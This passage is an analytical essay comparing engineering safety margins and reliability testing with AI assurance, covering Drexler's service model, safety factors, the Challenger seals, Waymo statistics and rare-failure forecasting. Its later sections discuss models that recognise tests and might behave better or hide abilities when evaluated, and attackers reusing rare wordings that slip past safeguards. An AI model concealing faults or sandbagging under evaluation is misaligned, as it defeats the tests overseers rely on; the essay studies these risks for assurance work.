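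Neither formula necessarily describes what happens during a task, either. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. An agent would complete 72 percent of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would then complete about 4 percent of ten-hour tasks, but with this mixture it completes 25 percent, nearly all of them easy. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a typical success curve of METR's type is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises during each task.

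Zhao then tested an assumption behind all these formulas, that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In each problem, the model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the last result by a number from one list and add a number from the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

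In three further experiments, one on a model from a different developer, models also did worse on the same steps in the longer version. On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt rather than from the request for more answers. So p can fall as n rises, and pⁿ with a fixed p can overestimate the chance of success. The models were fairly small and the task was artificial, but the result gives some support to Drexler's design. If long inputs cause some of the errors, a system may do better by giving each worker only the material for its own step.

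### One broad model, then teams

Drexler expected breadth to come from many separate systems. In his 2019 report he wrote, "Generality is a challenge, not a default", and pointed out that different networks recognised faces, classified images, translated and played Go. In his 2018 talk he doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea, because he couldn't see what single goal would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis.

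A single training goal, predicting the next fragment of text, turned out to cover both chemistry and Greek. A model that does this well across much of what people have written learns something about nearly every subject they write about. Developers could then adapt that one model to translate, summarise, answer questions and write programs, which had each needed a separate system. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett argues that the main gap in Drexler's report was its neglect of such broadly trained models. Drexler largely concedes this in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), saying he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become.

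Ngo's argument about shared faculties explains this outcome well. Translating a contract, summarising it and finding its loopholes all require understanding it, so training that ability once was more efficient than training it separately for each task. The broad model also had general knowledge that the expert systems lacked, such as the fact that a cholera patient needs fluids.

Since then, developers have been adding specialised parts back. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler argues that in such systems "generality itself becomes a specialty", because the large model interprets the request, selects what is needed from other components and leaves the detailed work to them.

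Drexler's economic argument is that many small models can be trained for the cost of one large one. Because developers increase a model's size and its training text together, a model ten times larger costs about a hundred times as much to train. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore pay for 100 models with 50 billion each. But each of the 100 would have to learn language and basic facts again, and somebody would have to choose the specialities and collect good data for them. Drexler acknowledges the costs of expertise and coordination, and says companies found it easier to keep scaling general models because of them. He expects AI assistance to reduce those costs.

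Many current teams consist of copies of one general model, or of a smaller relative, with different instructions, rather than specialists in his sense. In June 2025, Anthropic described a team in which a lead model split a research question into parts and several other models searched at the same time. The team did 90 percent better than a single model on the company's internal test, but used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also warned that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, which fits Ngo's point about tasks that don't split cleanly. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, which makes them weaker checkers than the independent models from different groups that Drexler recommends.

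Branwen's prediction has held up too. Companies now sell general agents that run programs, browse the web and send messages, although Drexler had titled one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value". A sympathetic guide to his work, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, notes that he says little about when people would want agents. But most of these agents do an assigned job and then stop, which is closer to Drexler's bounded services than to a machine pursuing its own goals.

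The evidence favours Drexler's critics on where general ability comes from. Nobody has achieved it by joining narrow systems together, whereas a broad model with narrow tools can do more than either could alone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise instead, which may be right for achieving the best performance in a single field.

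This weakens the engineering appeal of the original plan. An assembly of well-tested parts has a known operating range only if the part that chooses among them also has one, and in today's teams that part is a general model.

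## How do engineers justify a safety margin?

Drexler's 50 percent margin is enough only if engineers know how large their errors can be, so they have to find out how much loads and strengths vary. They have learned this from measurements and, often, from accidents.

### One factor, very different risks

The factor of safety is R/S, or strength divided by load. Designers usually take S to be the greatest load they expect, but averages make the arithmetic clearer. In an invented example, if a steelworks makes rods with an average strength of 150, and the heaviest load a rod bears in its life averages 100, the factor is 1.5.

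Some rods are weaker than average, though, and some meet unusually heavy loads. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, measures this scatter. Let it be 15 for strength and 20 for load. A rod breaks when R − S falls below zero. On average R − S is 50, and if strength and load vary independently, its standard deviation is √(15² + 20²), which is 25. The average is therefore two standard deviations away from failure. This distance is the *reliability index*, β:

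β = (mean R − mean S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

Here σ_R and σ_S are the two standard deviations. The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit the index to a 1969 paper by the engineer C. Allin Cornell. If strength and load both follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is Φ(−β), the share of the curve more than β standard deviations below its average. For an index of 2, that is about 2.3 percent, or one rod in 44.

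Suppose better furnaces and steadier loads halve both deviations, to 7.5 and 10. The index rises to 4 and the chance of failure drops to about 3 in 100,000, but the factor is still 1.5. A larger factor doesn't guarantee a lower risk either. Rods with an average strength of 200 have a factor of 2, but if the deviations are 30 and 40, the index is back to 2 and one rod in 44 breaks.

The size of a safety factor therefore depends on how well engineers know the scatter. Thoft-Christensen (2007) points out in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* that without any uncertainty, a factor only slightly above 1 would be enough. Some of the uncertainty is real variation in loads and materials, and a steelworks can reduce the variation in its steel through quality control. Some comes from testing too few samples, which engineers can reduce by testing more. The rest comes from the equations, since a beam's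 actual strength can differ from the calculated one even when every input is correct.

Designers can also apply a safety factor to the wrong quantity. The US National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577*, a 1980 proposal for new building rules, describes a structure whose own weight compresses the material at its base at 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls it apart at 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can bear 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by a fifth, to 600, the net pull reaches 200 and the margin is gone. Engineers have blamed this mistake for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England in 1965.

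The proposed rules put a separate factor on each load. Where weight helps to hold a structure down, the designer may count only 0.9 of it, and must multiply the wind load by 1.3. The net pull in the example is then 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290. This is more than the material can bear, so the designer must start again.

### Where the aircraft factor came from

American regulations require an airliner to withstand 1.5 times its limit load, the greatest load its designers expect in service. No calculation produced that number. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, reports that the factor was nominally 2 in the early 1920s, when designers couldn't predict wing loads accurately. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then, engineers had more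 flight data, and aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

Zipay and colleagues reject some engineers' belief that the safety factor of 1.5 is the ratio between the stress at which aluminium breaks and the stress at which it permanently bends. The Air Corps had already chosen 1.5 for tails when it began using the alloy in question, and the ratio ranges from 1.25 to 1.85 in a 1940 table of aircraft materials.

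Designers would like a lower factor because strength adds weight. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4 percent of an aircraft's structural weight. Zipay and colleagues offer a simple way to estimate how this would affect safety. It assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, that the limit load is three standard deviations out, and that every aircraft is exactly as strong as the rules require. With a factor of 1.5, the aircraft breaks at 4.5 standard deviations, which a load exceeds about 3 times in a million. Lowering the factor to 1.4 reduces the breaking point to 4.2 standard deviations, which a load exceeds about 13 times in a million. Under these assumptions, the lower factor makes a fatal overload about four times as likely.

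Aircraft sometimes meet loads above the limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up when it met a gust far stronger than its design allowed for. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over at 39,000 feet and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The plane lost part of its right wing's leading edge, but the crew landed it and everyone survived.

NASA accepts a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft. The figure comes from a study of the booster for the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. That study also required a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA programmes later used 1.4 without the second requirement and compensated for the thinner margin in other ways, such as updating the steering software on launch day to limit wind loads.

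### Why the boiler factor fell

Boiler explosions killed people throughout the nineteenth century. In March 1905 a boiler blew up at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, injuring 117 and flattening the building. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes this in a history as one of the most important accidents that led to its boiler code. The society began work on the code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a single 114-page book, which had grown to more than 16,000 pages by 2001.

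The code's main safety factor is the steel's breaking strength divided by the greatest stress a designer may allow in it. It was 5 until the Second World War, when the code's committee permitted 4, with extra requirements, to save steel. The committee also had some evidence that 4 was safe, since a number of boilers had run well at that figure in the 1930s under annual inspection. In 1999 the factor fell to 3.5. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* attributes this to half a century of progress in making, welding and inspecting steel, and in understanding how it cracks. The technical reports behind the change, which GlobalSpec summarises, also reviewed burst tests and records of failures.

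A wall designed to a safety factor of 3.5 can be up to an eighth thinner than one designed to 4. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board doesn't let owners of old boilers use the lower factor to raise their working pressure, because a vessel must keep to the stress that the code allowed when it was new. That is sensible, since better steelmaking in the 1990s didn't improve the steel in a boiler built in 1960.

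Designers can also use a smaller safety factor if they do more analysis. The ordinary rules don't require them to calculate the high local stresses around a corner or an opening, because the factor is meant to cover these. In 1968 ASME published alternative rules for designers who did calculate them. In its criteria for those rules, ASME (1969) explained that knowledge of these stresses could replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge."

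The boiler code is the best evidence for engineering adequacy in this history. The people who wrote it started with a large margin, without knowing the stresses in detail, and reduced it as they learned more. But they could set the initial margin only because they knew what a boiler had to withstand and that a thicker wall would withstand more.

### Should probabilities replace factors?

The same safety factor can mean one failure in 44 or one in more than 30,000, so engineers might do better to state the chance of failure instead. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the chance of failure is the only rational measure of safety. It reasons that load and strength both vary, so the ratio of strength to load (R/S) varies too, and no single value of it has any engineering significance.

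The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson disagrees. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, reports that engineers use safety factors to guard against five things:

- higher loads than they foresaw;
- weaker materials than they foresaw;
- an imperfect theory of how the part fails;
- ways of failing that nobody knows about;
- human error, for example in the design.

Probabilities can in principle cover variation in loads and materials, but designers care most about extreme loads and exceptionally weak parts, for which they have the least data. Engineers often assume that the logarithms of strength and load, rather than strength and load themselves, follow a bell curve. For the rods with the larger scatter, this assumption raises the calculated chance of failure from 2.3 to about 2.9 percent. For the rods with the smaller scatter, it roughly quadruples the chance, from 3 to about 12 in 100,000. The averages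 and standard deviations are the same under both assumptions, and a few hundred test results would fit either curve.

Hansson's other three items are harder still, because each is a way the calculation itself might be wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, since the analysis may be mistaken.

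A supporter of probabilities could reply that the chance of a faulty analysis is one more probability to include. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is wrong, and a ship with a faulty analysis has one chance in a hundred of sinking, then the risk of sinking is at least 1 in 100,000, even if the analysis itself gives one in a billion. This calculation helps explain why lifeboats are worth having, but it isn't a measurement of the risk, because nearly all of the total comes from two guesses.

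Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities help them set priorities and compare safety measures. In most applications, though, there is too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, include safety reserves among 24 principles that engineers use, along with removing hazards, making systems fail safely and following safe procedures. They find that many of these principles make more sense when one distinguishes *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *uncertainty*, where they aren't.

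NASA's engineers are much stricter about what a safety factor is for. Zipay and colleagues write that the factor of 1.5 covers loads above the limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. It is not meant to cover mistakes in the analysis, variation in materials or badly drilled holes, though it may happen to save an aircraft with a manufacturing fault. Designers must account for material variation separately, by using strengths with an agreed statistical basis.

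The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Extra strength does help against a badly drilled hole, as Hansson's list implies, but the designer may already need that strength for something else. If a part is 20 percent too weak and its load is 20 percent too high, a safety factor of 1.5 falls to 1.5 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 1, which leaves no margin. Aircraft can have a thinner margin than boilers long had because other precautions deal with most of the uncertainty, whereas the margin for boilers had to cover nearly everything.

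Hansson's claim about unknown causes also needs qualifying, because extra strength protects against an unknown cause only if that cause adds load or removes strength. Making a ship stronger does not protect a passenger from a fault in its navigation. Knowing that unknown causes exist also doesn't help anyone choose between a safety factor of 1.5 and one of 4. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, therefore regard such rules as methods for deciding with incomplete data, not as standards of what makes the decision right.

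When engineers have brought probabilities into their codes, they have still relied on experience to set the level of safety. For the 1980 building rules, Ellingwood, Cornell and two colleagues calculated the reliability index of beams, columns and other members that met the existing codes. It was typically about 3.0 for ordinary and snow loads, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes. Assuming a bell curve, an index of 1.75 means a 4 percent chance that a member reaches its limit. They noted that the usual earthquake calculations might be overcautious, and did not conclude that buildings were unsafe. They chose new factors that would keep the index roughly where it was and left the profession to debate whether it should be higher. They used the index to compare steel with concrete and snow with wind, but based their standard of safety on buildings that had performed well.

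### Challenger

NASA officials once claimed a safety factor for rubber seals that were already failing. The seals, called O-rings, closed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights, hot gas had leaked past a seal or burned into it, once to a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three." On 28 January 1986, a booster joint on the shuttle Challenger leaked, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

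The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, called this a strange use of the term. His example was a bridge that can supposedly carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected traffic, the bridge has no factor of safety, even though it hasn't collapsed, because the design allowed for no cracks at all. The designers of the O-rings hadn't expected any erosion either, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

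NASA had a formula for the erosion, which assumed that the depth rose as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber. The exponent came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. Because of that scatter alone, a predicted depth of one third could turn out to be two thirds, which would cut the claimed factor from 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet also depended on holes in a layer of putty, which nobody could predict. Gas could also blow past a seal that had barely eroded, and the cutting experiment did not test that kind of failure. The air at the launch was about 2 °C, some 8 degrees colder than at any earlier one, and cold rubber is slow to spring back and close a gap.

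An empirical rule can be good enough for engineering, as the Wright brothers' rule for lift was. But the data scattered widely around NASA's formula, which covered only one way the seal could fail, and officials used the formula to explain away a warning.

Estimating probabilities did not prevent this kind of reasoning. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

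Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had been similarly loosened. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing, which is a factor of 2. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A factor of 2 would have put the limit at about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Later tests produced cracks after only 1,150. Officials also argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, so by their definition no engine had failed. They may have been right that cracks grew slowly enough to catch between flights, but their only evidence was a few long runs with cracked blades.

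### What a margin depends on

None of these margins required a complete theory. Thoft-Christensen writes that the older structural codes recorded practice that experience had shown to be satisfactory, and that they achieved high standards of safety even though engineers did not understand all the uncertainties. In the early 1970s, structural failures killed only about 14 people a year in Britain, roughly half of them during construction. But experience can justify a margin only under certain conditions.

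To justify a safety margin, engineers have to be able to measure the load on the same scale as the strength. Aircraft designers couldn't make much sense of a standard safety factor until flight data showed them what a limit load was. Bridges have a natural scale in tonnes, and boilers have one in pressure. A threshold for an AI model usually marks a level of capability, which doesn't measure how much strain the model's safeguards can take.

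The designer also has to know how the part can fail. The 1969 boiler criteria list eight ways, including buckling, brittle fracture and fatigue from repeated loading, and no single limit on stress prevents them all. Designers prevent brittle fracture by choosing a tougher steel, because thickening the wall can make brittle fracture more likely. A margin protects against an unforeseen kind of failure only by chance.

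Engineers have to establish a structure's strength by testing it. Zipay and colleagues describe how some spacecraft engineers came to believe that a safety factor of 2 excused them from testing a structure. Early in the shuttle programme, NASA allowed a calculated factor of 2 for modifications to military payloads that had already passed their tests. NASA also accepted it for some other untested parts, and over the years designers turned it into a general rule. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor can't make up for a brittle material or a mistake about which parts carry the load.

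Starting with small tests is cheaper. Feynman writes that engineers usually develop an aircraft engine by testing the materials first, then the parts, then the whole engine, whereas NASA designed and put together the shuttle's main engine all at once. When that engine's blades cracked, the cause might have been the oxygen, the heat of starting up, vibration or a flaw in the metal, and engineers had to risk a complete engine to find out.

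Behaviour also has to change smoothly between the points that engineers have tested. A steel cable that holds 100 tonnes and 150 tonnes will hold 125. A turbine blade might run safely at low speed and at full speed but crack at some speed in between, where the vibrations match its natural frequency. Software can behave much less smoothly. A tiny rounding change broke the neural network that Rahimi and Recht described in 2017. If behaviour can jump like this, a margin measured at one point may not exist a short distance away.

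Engineers also need failures they can learn from. Thoft-Christensen notes that most structures never collapse, so engineers rarely find out how much strength they had in reserve. He recommends designs that give ample warning before they fail, and larger margins for parts that break suddenly. A crack in a turbine blade is a warning of this kind, because an engine can run for some time before the blade breaks. American aviation rules counted the crack itself as a failure, which made the real factor of safety greater than 2. The engineers who wrote the boiler code had thousands of explosions to learn from. If the first failure is a catastrophe nobody can recover from, engineers cannot use it to choose a margin.

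## How much can testing alone prove?

A boilermaker can add a safety margin by thickening a wall, but a programmer has no similar option. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and that usually no identifiable stress gets too high beforehand. A developer who has no theory of when a program fails can still run it many times and count the failures.

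### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and a developer runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a clean record would be very lucky. Statisticians often draw the line at 5 percent and ask how large p can be before a clean record becomes less likely than that. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

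p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Ten thousand tests without a failure still allow for a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write that language models answer billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures daily. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

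The tests also have to be independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds the same way to all rewordings of a situation, the developer has in effect run 100 tests and the bound is 3 percent. The bound also depends on noticing the failures, and it doubles if the grader catches only half of them.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Some critical airliner equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

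In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

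Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one study, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

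Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing.

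An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe the claim before testing starts. They insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation, which in other kinds of engineering can come from a well-tested theory or from making only small changes to a trusted design. A developer's good reputation is a much weaker foundation. If a method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, an observer with no other information should still allow one chance in twelve that the next one fails.

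Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Software-related accidents came from faulty requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers didn't deal with the failure of a single sensor. Engineers review and analyse aircraft code as well as testing it, and they understand in detail how it works. Nobody has that understanding of a large trained network, so assessors have to rely on testing it from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say delivers "very low confidence".

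There are exceptions to these limits. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could reach the same standard in 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit, and agree that cheap computing now allows far more testing. They add that doubts then shift to the testing software and to whatever decides which answers are correct.

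Language models are closer to these exceptions than flight controls are. A company that answers billions of queries a day has enough computing power to run a billion tests. Choosing a billion realistic questions and judging the answers will be much harder.

### Self-driving cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers were involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

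Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so the relative error at 95 percent confidence is 1.96/√x. Setting this to 0.2 gives x = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to reach 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

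Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has nearly covered the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 percent. It also estimates 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82 percent.

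These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 of the most serious crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Even if the cars' true average over this distance were 8 such crashes, the probability of seeing 3 or fewer would be below 5 percent. An earlier peer-reviewed study also found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries over 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

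Deaths are still too rare to compare the fleet with human drivers on deaths alone. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet twice as safe or twice as dangerous could easily have the same number by chance.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the report numbers so others can check its work. It admits no perfect comparison exists, partly because people don't report all their crashes. It also marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Because only about three serious crashes are on record, a few unknown cases could noticeably change the percentage, though they probably wouldn't reverse the result.

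Counting works here because the cars have a restricted operating range. Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same cities, on surface streets but not freeways, and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most. The record comes from carrying passengers in those places, so there is little doubt that it represents that task. It would be much weaker evidence about driving on a snowy mountain road. Waymo could also expand gradually and learn from its failures because a crash usually harms only a few people.

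But most of this evidence didn't exist when Waymo was deciding whether to remove the human driver. The company describes its crash data as retrospective validation. Waymo uses a *safety case* to assess whether the cars are ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

All these calculations assume that test cases come from the same distribution as real use, meaning that each kind of situation is equally common in both. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one real request in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and that the model fails on a tenth of those. That is one failure per 10,000 requests, or 100,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. The developer would not find any of these failures by repeating the existing tests.

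Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The developer of a general model has much less control over what people ask it than the taxi company has over which streets its cars use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a model's operating environment is typically unknown, and that people use systems in "off-label or imaginative ways". New abilities make this worse because if a model becomes good enough to manage someone's accounts, people will start asking it to, and records of what they asked an older model won't contain those requests.

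Some users also search for failures. A developer can use the rule of three to estimate how often a randomly chosen request will fail, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a million random tests may well miss it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and share it. Because a model's answers vary, attackers can also succeed by repeating a request. A request that works one time in 100 has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300.

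### Models that recognise a test

A language model might behave differently because someone is testing it, which a bridge or a conventional program normally wouldn't do. To do this, the model must be able to distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognize tests by showing it a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asking which are which. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect discrimination gets 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tried this on nine models with 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

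Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's others, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. All 12 are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current models may well score higher.

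Other evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. In all six models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical classifier could use this activity alone to separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to tell them apart grows with model size along a power law.

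Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it unprompted. But models do sometimes raise the subject themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later, according to an Anthropic finding that Li and colleagues cite. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is not good evidence that it is unaware of the test, since models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time.

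A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, or worse because nothing real is at stake. It could also hide an ability, which would undermine the tests developers use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Nobody has good measurements of how often this happens, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering internal signals linked to awareness of testing.

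Suppose a model conceals a fault whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Then only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests provide any evidence about the fault, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, clean tests provide no evidence about the fault, however many are run.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a partial remedy of building tests from real conversations. They delete the last reply in a conversation and have the new model write its own. Because the user's messages are genuine, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Such tests are probably more realistic than invented ones, but they can only cover what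 people have already asked older models.

### Forecasting rare failures

Counting passes and failures wastes information, because a test the model barely passed counts the same as one it passed easily. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is giving one particular harmful answer, the developer can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive token.

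Most of the risk often comes from the few worst queries. A larger set of queries is likely to contain a worse one, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase is fairly regular. If p_max is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, then for large n, roughly:

−log p_max = C × n^(−k)

The developer estimates the constants C and k from the ten riskiest queries in a small sample. The form of the curve comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

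In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But if p_max is the worst query's chance of producing one, −log₁₀ p_max has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The formula predicts that the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60.

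Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries underestimated it 72 percent of the time. The first method did better because it relies on extreme value theory, which uses only the worst cases, whereas a bell curve depends mostly on the ordinary ones.

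This improves on the rule of three because a developer can get a warning before anything has gone wrong. But the forecast still depends on an empirical rule holding beyond the range where it was measured. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were hundreds of thousands of queries, far short of the billions that people send each day. A sample of 900 queries might also include none of the kind that matters most.

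Like counting, the method has a basic weakness in assuming that test and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. Evaluation awareness could also distort the forecasts if a model's elicitation probabilities are lower when it recognises a test.

A developer could instead search for inputs that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues note that the developer may then find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. They also suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic. The queries there are real, and the developer can update the estimate as people's habits change, but the model is already in use by then.

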